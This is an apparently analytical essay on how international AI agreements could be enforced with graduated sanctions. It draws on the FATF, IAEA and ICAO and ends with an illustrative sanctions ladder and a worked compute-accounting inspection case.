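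A country with nothing illegal to hide may still have good reasons to refuse an inspection. Unlike a driver taking a breath test, a state that opens a data centre might reveal many secrets. Daley points out that inspectors could learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites serve the security services and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Modern analysis increases the risk, because a rival can store harmless-looking records and draw new conclusions from them years later.

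Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of guilt when honest states often have their own reasons to refuse. Suppose a state has one flag against it, which implies a 24 per cent chance of guilt. If 90 per cent of guilty states would refuse an inspection but only 10 per cent of honest ones would, a refusal raises that chance to 74 per cent. If half of honest states would also refuse, it rises to only 36 per cent. A heavy penalty for refusal would then fall mostly on innocent states, and the countries with the most to protect, including the leading AI powers, might never sign.

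Governments faced this problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each additional inspection would have helped to distinguish earthquakes from explosions, but it would also have given spies another opportunity. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed on-site inspections.

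Inspectors can make a refusal more suspicious by asking for less information. Baker and colleagues describe automated tests that would examine a model or its training records inside a secure system and report only whether the state had complied. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what information leaves the building, but he doubts that anyone has yet shown this can work against a hostile government. Inspection was simpler under a 1987 missile treaty, when thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate.

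Monitoring what physically leaves a facility would not be enough, because a trained model can be sent out over a cable. But an agreement could let a state choose among several kinds of check, such as an automated test, interviews with its engineers, or a visit by inspectors from a country it trusts. A state that is only protecting military secrets should be able to accept at least one of these, and a state that rejected them all would have few innocent explanations.

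## Which features would carry over to AI obligations?

The FATF, the IAEA and ICAO each begin by checking on a government and can end by causing its country a serious loss, but they handle almost everything in between differently.

| | FATF | IAEA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A set number of poor marks, or nomination by a delegation | A breach, or inability to verify that no material went into weapons | An immediate risk to international flights |
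| Evidence standard | Experts' judgement of laws in force and their results | More likely than not, in Carlson's reading | Records showing that the state let someone operate below minimum standards |
| Decision rule | Consensus, with extra weight for a regional panel | Majority of the Board, then a Security Council vote open to veto | A headquarters committee; members do not vote |
| Time limits | Usually 12 months before listing, then a deadline for each task | None in the Statute | 15 days to reply; publication after 90 days |
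| Who imposes the cost | Banks, and governments that add their own rules | The Security Council, or governments acting alone | Other countries' aviation authorities |
| Exit | All tasks done, then a visit | No set test | Proof of repair, normally followed by a visit |

An AI agreement could combine features from several institutions. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on these and other bodies, argues that it is more useful to ask which functions AI needs than which institution it resembles. The same approach works for penalties, so a treaty could take its deadlines from ICAO and its rule on missing evidence from the IAEA.

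How well a feature transfers depends on what governments have promised. They could promise to supervise their AI companies, to declare their computing power and large training runs, or to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of system.

| Feature | Duty to supervise companies | Duty to declare computing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the state's oversight | Good fit | Partial, because a tidy register can have gaps | Poor fit if the government is the violator |
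| Thresholds set in advance | Good fit | Good fit, if revised every year | Only for what inspectors can measure |
| Action plans with deadlines | Good fit | Good fit for poor records | Poor fit, because they give a cheat time |
| Public listing | Good fit | Useful if suppliers react | Weak by itself |
| Penalties applied by others | Useful in mild forms | Good fit | Necessary, but loses force over time |
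| Report to a political body | Seldom needed | Last resort | Necessary, but open to veto |
| Automatic restoration of penalties | Useful | Good fit | Useful among states that accept it |
| Defined way off the list | Good fit | Good fit | Hard, because copies of a model can survive |

### Reviewing the regulator

ICAO's auditors treat a fault at an airport as evidence about the government's oversight. Singh's *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a presentation from ICAO's Asia and Pacific office, describes a country whose rules required flight checks of radio navigation aids every six or twelve months. Two of its airports had gone without these checks since 2019. ICAO faulted the country's aviation authority for leaving the equipment in use.

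An auditor could detect a regulator's failure to enforce AI rules without examining any models. Suppose the law requires a safety test before each release, but the regulator's files contain only four tests for nine released models. The regulator has failed, even if all nine models are safe. Checking the files also keeps foreign auditors away from trade secrets.

Auditing works less well for declarations. Auditors can compare a register of data centres with customs and electricity records, but they would miss a site that appears in none of the three. Auditing compliance with a ban assumes that the regulator is independent of the violator. If the government is training the forbidden model, its regulator is unlikely to report it.

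Audits would also have to be more frequent. The FATF plans a six-year cycle for its current evaluations, and in six years a government could pass an AI law, earn a good mark and then repeal the law. An AI body could borrow the FATF's rule for this problem. If a country's compliance drops sharply between evaluations, for example because a court has stripped an authority of its powers, the Plenary can demand a new report.

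### Thresholds and deadlines

When a fixed number of poor marks triggers a review, no government has to accuse another. Politics still affects the thresholds that members choose. The FATF's rules of April 2022 exempted countries with less than 5 billion dollars in financial assets from active review. By October 2024, the FATF had doubled that figure, before listing any country under the new rules.

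An AI agreement would need to change its limit on training compute even more often. The treaty could set only the procedure for revising the limit and let a technical committee make the revisions each year. Thresholds for supervision would need updating less often. For instance, members could agree to start a review when a regulator has left ten serious incident reports unanswered for 60 days.

Action plans suit governments that want to comply but can't yet do so. Unlike the FATF's plans, ICAO's include a step that removes the danger while the government fixes the underlying problem. In one of Singh's examples, a country had published landing approaches without properly checking them for obstacles. ICAO told it to suspend the approaches at once, then have a qualified designer review them, and in the longer term set up a proper approval process. An AI regulator that had licensed untested models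 could likewise suspend those licences within a week and take a year to hire testers.

If the obligation is a ban, a long compliance deadline mostly helps the violator, because a government that has six months to close a secret project can use that time to finish it.

### Who would play the banks' part?

Listing a country has little effect on it unless others respond. Banks respond to FATF listings, and four kinds of company could do the same for an AI body's listings, but few of them have the banks' motives.

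Chip makers have the most power because so few companies can make advanced chips. But a chip maker that shunned a listed country might lose one of its largest customers, whereas the banks mostly gave up small ones, so it would probably keep selling until its government made it stop. In practice, chip makers would be enforcing export controls, which are legal orders rather than a market reaction.

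Even a complete halt in chip sales would take time to hurt, because the chips already delivered would keep working. Like the FAA's Category 2 rating, it would prevent growth without reducing existing capacity. If other countries doubled their computing power every year and the sanctioned country could add none, its computing power relative to theirs would fall to an eighth of its original level in three years.

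Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can act much faster. They can close an account the same day and cut off one laboratory without affecting a nearby hospital. They could also check their customers' identities, as banks do. But a provider based in the listed country will probably obey its own government, so this penalty works best against states that rent their computing power abroad.

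Insurers could help enforce AI obligations if the law required AI developers to carry insurance. Many ports already turn away ships that have no proof of insurance against oil pollution, which gives insurers influence over which ships can trade. An insurer might charge more to cover a model from a country with a failing regulator. This would not affect a secret government project, because a state laboratory would not need insurance.

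Trager and colleagues rely on importers to enforce the rules, but acknowledge that global supply chains can make it nearly impossible for a regulator to see how AI was used in a product. A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips but cannot tell which model helped design a car's brakes. Import bans would be much easier to apply to AI services sold directly to foreign customers.

Trager and colleagues argue that a single major AI failure anywhere could frighten investors and turn the public against the technology, as nuclear accidents did with nuclear power. That gives leading developers some reason of their own to want weak regulators publicly named, including foreign ones, but much less reason to stop selling in those regulators' countries.

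### What other states can take away

Members can cut off anything a country needs to keep receiving, such as new chips, repairs, rented computing, foreign customers, and access to models that run on a foreign company's servers. They cannot take back model weights that someone has downloaded, published research, or the skills of trained engineers. A country that already has a good open model therefore loses less if it is cut off from a closed one.

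Open models also weaken the threat to cut off chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military uses, states will have much less reason to stockpile the chips that other countries control. This is a strong objection to using chip supply to control how people use AI, but a weaker one for the largest training runs, which still need many advanced chips.

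Excluding a country from a technology may also push it to make its own. Export controls encourage substitutes, and AI Frontiers expects the controls to gain the controlling countries only some time. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite tight controls. The threat of exclusion is therefore most effective before anyone carries it out, because afterwards the excluded country invests in alternatives.

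A short penalty with a clear end should do less of this damage than an open-ended one. If building a chip industry takes ten years, a company that expects to regain its supplier in six months has little reason to fund one. A government that fears repeated exclusion might fund one anyway, so members would be wise to reserve the country-wide cut-off for violations serious enough to justify permanently losing some of their leverage.

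### Political bodies, default rules and exits

ICAO can warn its members about a dangerous regulator without asking them to vote, and an AI body could do the same when it finds that a country's licensing office has no staff. Governments need a vote before imposing a serious penalty. The IAEA's experience suggests keeping that vote away from the Security Council if possible, because enforcement there has depended on the preferences of the great powers (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

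Snapback showed that members can agree in advance to let penalties return despite a later veto. But two months after six Security Council resolutions on Iran came back into force, four Western governments were still asking the IAEA's Board to clarify what the agency should report about them, according to a UK government statement (2025). An AI treaty should therefore restore the inspectors' mandate, the committee and the budget at the same time as the penalty.

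Chip exports would allow a simpler version. Exporting countries could issue six-month licences that renew only if the AI body confirms that the buyer's government is still cooperating. Nobody would have to vote for a penalty, since supply would stop by default without that confirmation. If the body were paralysed, every buyer would lose supply, so the rule would need an exception for countries with no open case.

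The Iran deal also included a clear way out of sanctions. Resolution 2231 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) asked the IAEA to report as soon as it had verified a specific list of Iranian actions, and that report ended the earlier sanctions without another vote. A country that has failed to supervise its companies or declare its data centres could regain its standing in the same way, by completing a specific list of verified actions.

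Sanctions for breaking a ban on an AI model would be harder to lift, because nobody can prove that every copy of the model is gone. If members demanded such proof, an offender could never satisfy them and would have no reason to cooperate. Members would have to settle for what inspectors can check, such as whether chips are accounted for, records are open and engineers are available for interview. They might also add a fixed period of closer monitoring.

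### Which methods fit which duties?

The FATF's and ICAO's methods suit a duty to supervise companies. Those bodies' records suggest that an AI body using the same methods would probably bring about better laws and more active regulators, but might not reduce the number of dangerous models.

For declarations of computing, the IAEA's accounting and its rule on claims it cannot verify would both carry over to chips, but its procedure after a finding is a poor model because it has no deadlines. The best combination is the IAEA's rule on unverified claims with ICAO's deadlines.

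None of the three has enforced a ban against a major power. The IAEA has never had to try, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons. States have tried to enforce other treaties against major powers, or at least had reason to. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the convention that bans them. The convention has no inspectors, and defectors revealed the programme.

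In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but that the OPCW did not conduct an official investigation. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next February. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads.

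The New START case suggests that major powers keep limits on each other when each can answer a breach in kind, with or without an institution. But they may not agree to such limits at all. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They consider it too early to say whether AI calls for a non-proliferation treaty, verified restrictions or a single international project with a monopoly. If AI proves decisive in war, there is little historical reason to expect graduated sanctions to restrain the United States or China.

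### Could the United States and China ignore it?

The United States and China could ignore a listing far more easily than Thailand or Monaco could. Most chip suppliers are in the United States and allied countries, so no one is well placed to cut off the American supply. The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022, for reasons unrelated to an AI treaty, and threatening to withhold chips that China already cannot buy would put no pressure on it. A treaty that first allowed some sales to China would give the other members something to withdraw.

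Either country could also sponsor a rival organisation. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping bodies and warn that dissatisfied governments will choose whichever one suits them best or create alternatives. The FATF's list is powerful partly because banks everywhere consult the same list. If Washington and Beijing backed competing lists, each cloud company would follow its own government's list.

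An agreement can be useful without binding the two strongest states, because many other countries host data centres or could lower their standards to attract them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might start and expand later, and think that having this alternative could itself help bring about a wider agreement. But an agreement that didn't bind the two strongest states would leave the most capable laboratories outside, or inside only for as long as their governments chose. A ban on the most dangerous systems would fail with that gap, which only a direct bargain between the two powers could close.

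### Is it too slow?

A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be about five times the computing that GPT-4 probably took. A site with 20,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach it in 58 days, and one with 100,000 would reach it in 12. In 2026, the FATF took at least 17 months to get from a poor report to a listing. The smaller site could complete about nine runs of that size in 17 months.

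ICAO is quicker. According to Singh, its committee has 15 days to confirm a suspected safety concern, and the state then has 15 days to respond, so other governments can learn of the concern in about a month. That is soon enough to interrupt the 58-day run but not the 12-day one.

An AI body could adapt the IAEA's approach to scheduling inspections and set its deadlines by how long each site would need to reach the limit, so that the largest clusters had only days to answer. No committee can keep up with deadlines shorter than about a week, so governments would then have to rely on advance licensing, with operators refusing to start large unlicensed jobs. Penalties would serve to deter operators from skipping the licence, but could not be expected to stop a run already under way.

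### Who gets listed, and what a finding permits

A list could easily fill up with countries that have little to do with advanced AI. In the 2022 figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce, the United States had 16 significant machine learning systems, Britain had eight, China had three, and no other country had more than two. Most governments would therefore be judged on regulatory capacity they hardly needed.

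An AI body could avoid this by reviewing countries in order of the computing power on their territory, much as the FATF now gives priority to large financial centres. The United States and China would come first. If they refused review, everyone would know early that the system did not cover them. A small country that hosted a huge foreign data centre would rightly move up the queue.

A more serious worry is that a finding could help to justify an attack, as Iran says the IAEA's did in June 2025. The risk may be greater in AI because one draft treaty explicitly allows military strikes. Members could reduce the risk by wording findings narrowly, such as "a quarter of this site's computing lacks records", and by keeping the locations of sensitive sites out of public documents. The treaty could also state that findings authorise only the penalties it lists. These measures would not stop a government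 determined to attack, but such a government would have suspicions even without inspectors, and neutral inspectors can prove a suspicion wrong.

AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear comparison altogether, arguing that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, needs no scarce ingredient like plutonium, and gains strategic value by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. It recommends standards bodies such as ICAO as better models. The lack of a scarce ingredient is a good reason to doubt that inspectors could ever account for AI as tightly as for nuclear material. But the gradual gain in strategic value favours graduated sanctions, because a small penalty can be enough when a small breach brings only a small advantage. A small penalty would not be enough for a first nuclear weapon, and it would not be enough for AI either if one training run could produce a lasting lead.

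### An illustrative ladder

The ladder of sanctions below is a made-up example of how these features might fit together. No government has proposed it, and other numbers would be just as defensible. It assumes that each member must license any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that operators of large data centres file quarterly reports on their computing use.

| Step | Trigger | Evidence | Time limit | Decision | Cost | Exit |
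|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Accounts and licences do not match | One indicator, such as power use | 7 days to answer | Secretariat | None; the question is private | An answer that fits the records |
| 2. Inspection | The answer does not settle the matter | An unexplained gap larger than the licensing limit | Access within 10 days | Secretariat, unless two-thirds of members object | A visit, and a pause at the site if a run may be under way | No unlicensed run, and sound records |
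| 3. Repair plan | The regulator missed a run or kept poor records | More likely than not | 30 days for a stopgap, 6 months for the rest | Expert panel, by majority | Staff time, with aid for poor states | Panel confirms each task |
| 4. Listing | Refusal of every kind of inspection, a missed plan, or a deliberate unlicensed run | The refusal itself, or more likely than not | 14 days' warning | Automatic, unless two-thirds of members object | Public notice; no new chips or cloud contracts for the operator | A visit within 60 days of the state's request, or the listing lapses |
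| 5. Suspension | 90 more days of refusal, or a second deliberate run | The refusal, or two independent kinds of evidence | Ends after 6 months unless renewed | Two-thirds of members, without the accused | No new advanced chips for the country, and no vote | Access restored and computing accounted for |

A listing would take effect by default so that a single ally of the listed country could not block it, while the country-wide penalty would need broad support. A listing would lapse if no inspectors came, which would spare a country the long wait that Syria and Yemen have had for an FATF visit.

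Suppose a middle-income country has a site with 40,000 H100s. The operator reports 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of small jobs over a 90-day quarter, none of which needed a licence. The secretariat assumes that chips run at half their peak speed, which would give a total of 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The gap of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is large enough to contain an unreported run above the limit.

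The secretariat asks for an explanation. Five days later the government replies that a faulty network held the chips to 35 per cent of their peak speed. At that speed the total would be about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the gap would shrink to 0.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The answer is plausible, but a government that was cheating would say the same thing, so the case goes to inspection.

Inspectors run test programs on the machines and measure 40 per cent. That implies a total of 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and leaves 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> unexplained, which is too little for a licensable run. Because an operator could slow its chips for the test, they also check the electricity company's records for the quarter, which are consistent with the lower speed. Two gaps of this size could together hide one forbidden run, so they check the previous quarter as well and find no gap.

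The inspectors lack grounds for a listing, but they have found that the regulator never checked the operator's accounts and that almost a quarter of the site's computing is unrecorded. The panel gives the country a repair plan that requires the site to start logging every large job within 30 days and the regulator to audit all the country's big data centres within six months. The country loses no chips, and the public never hears of the case.

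If the operator did cheat, it got away with something smaller than the treaty forbids, and the new logs would make it harder to cheat again. The ladder also has a weakness that isn't visible in this case, because a run at the limit takes 29 days on 40,000 chips and quarterly accounts could reveal it only after it had finished. Monthly accounts would shorten the delay but require more paperwork from every honest operator.
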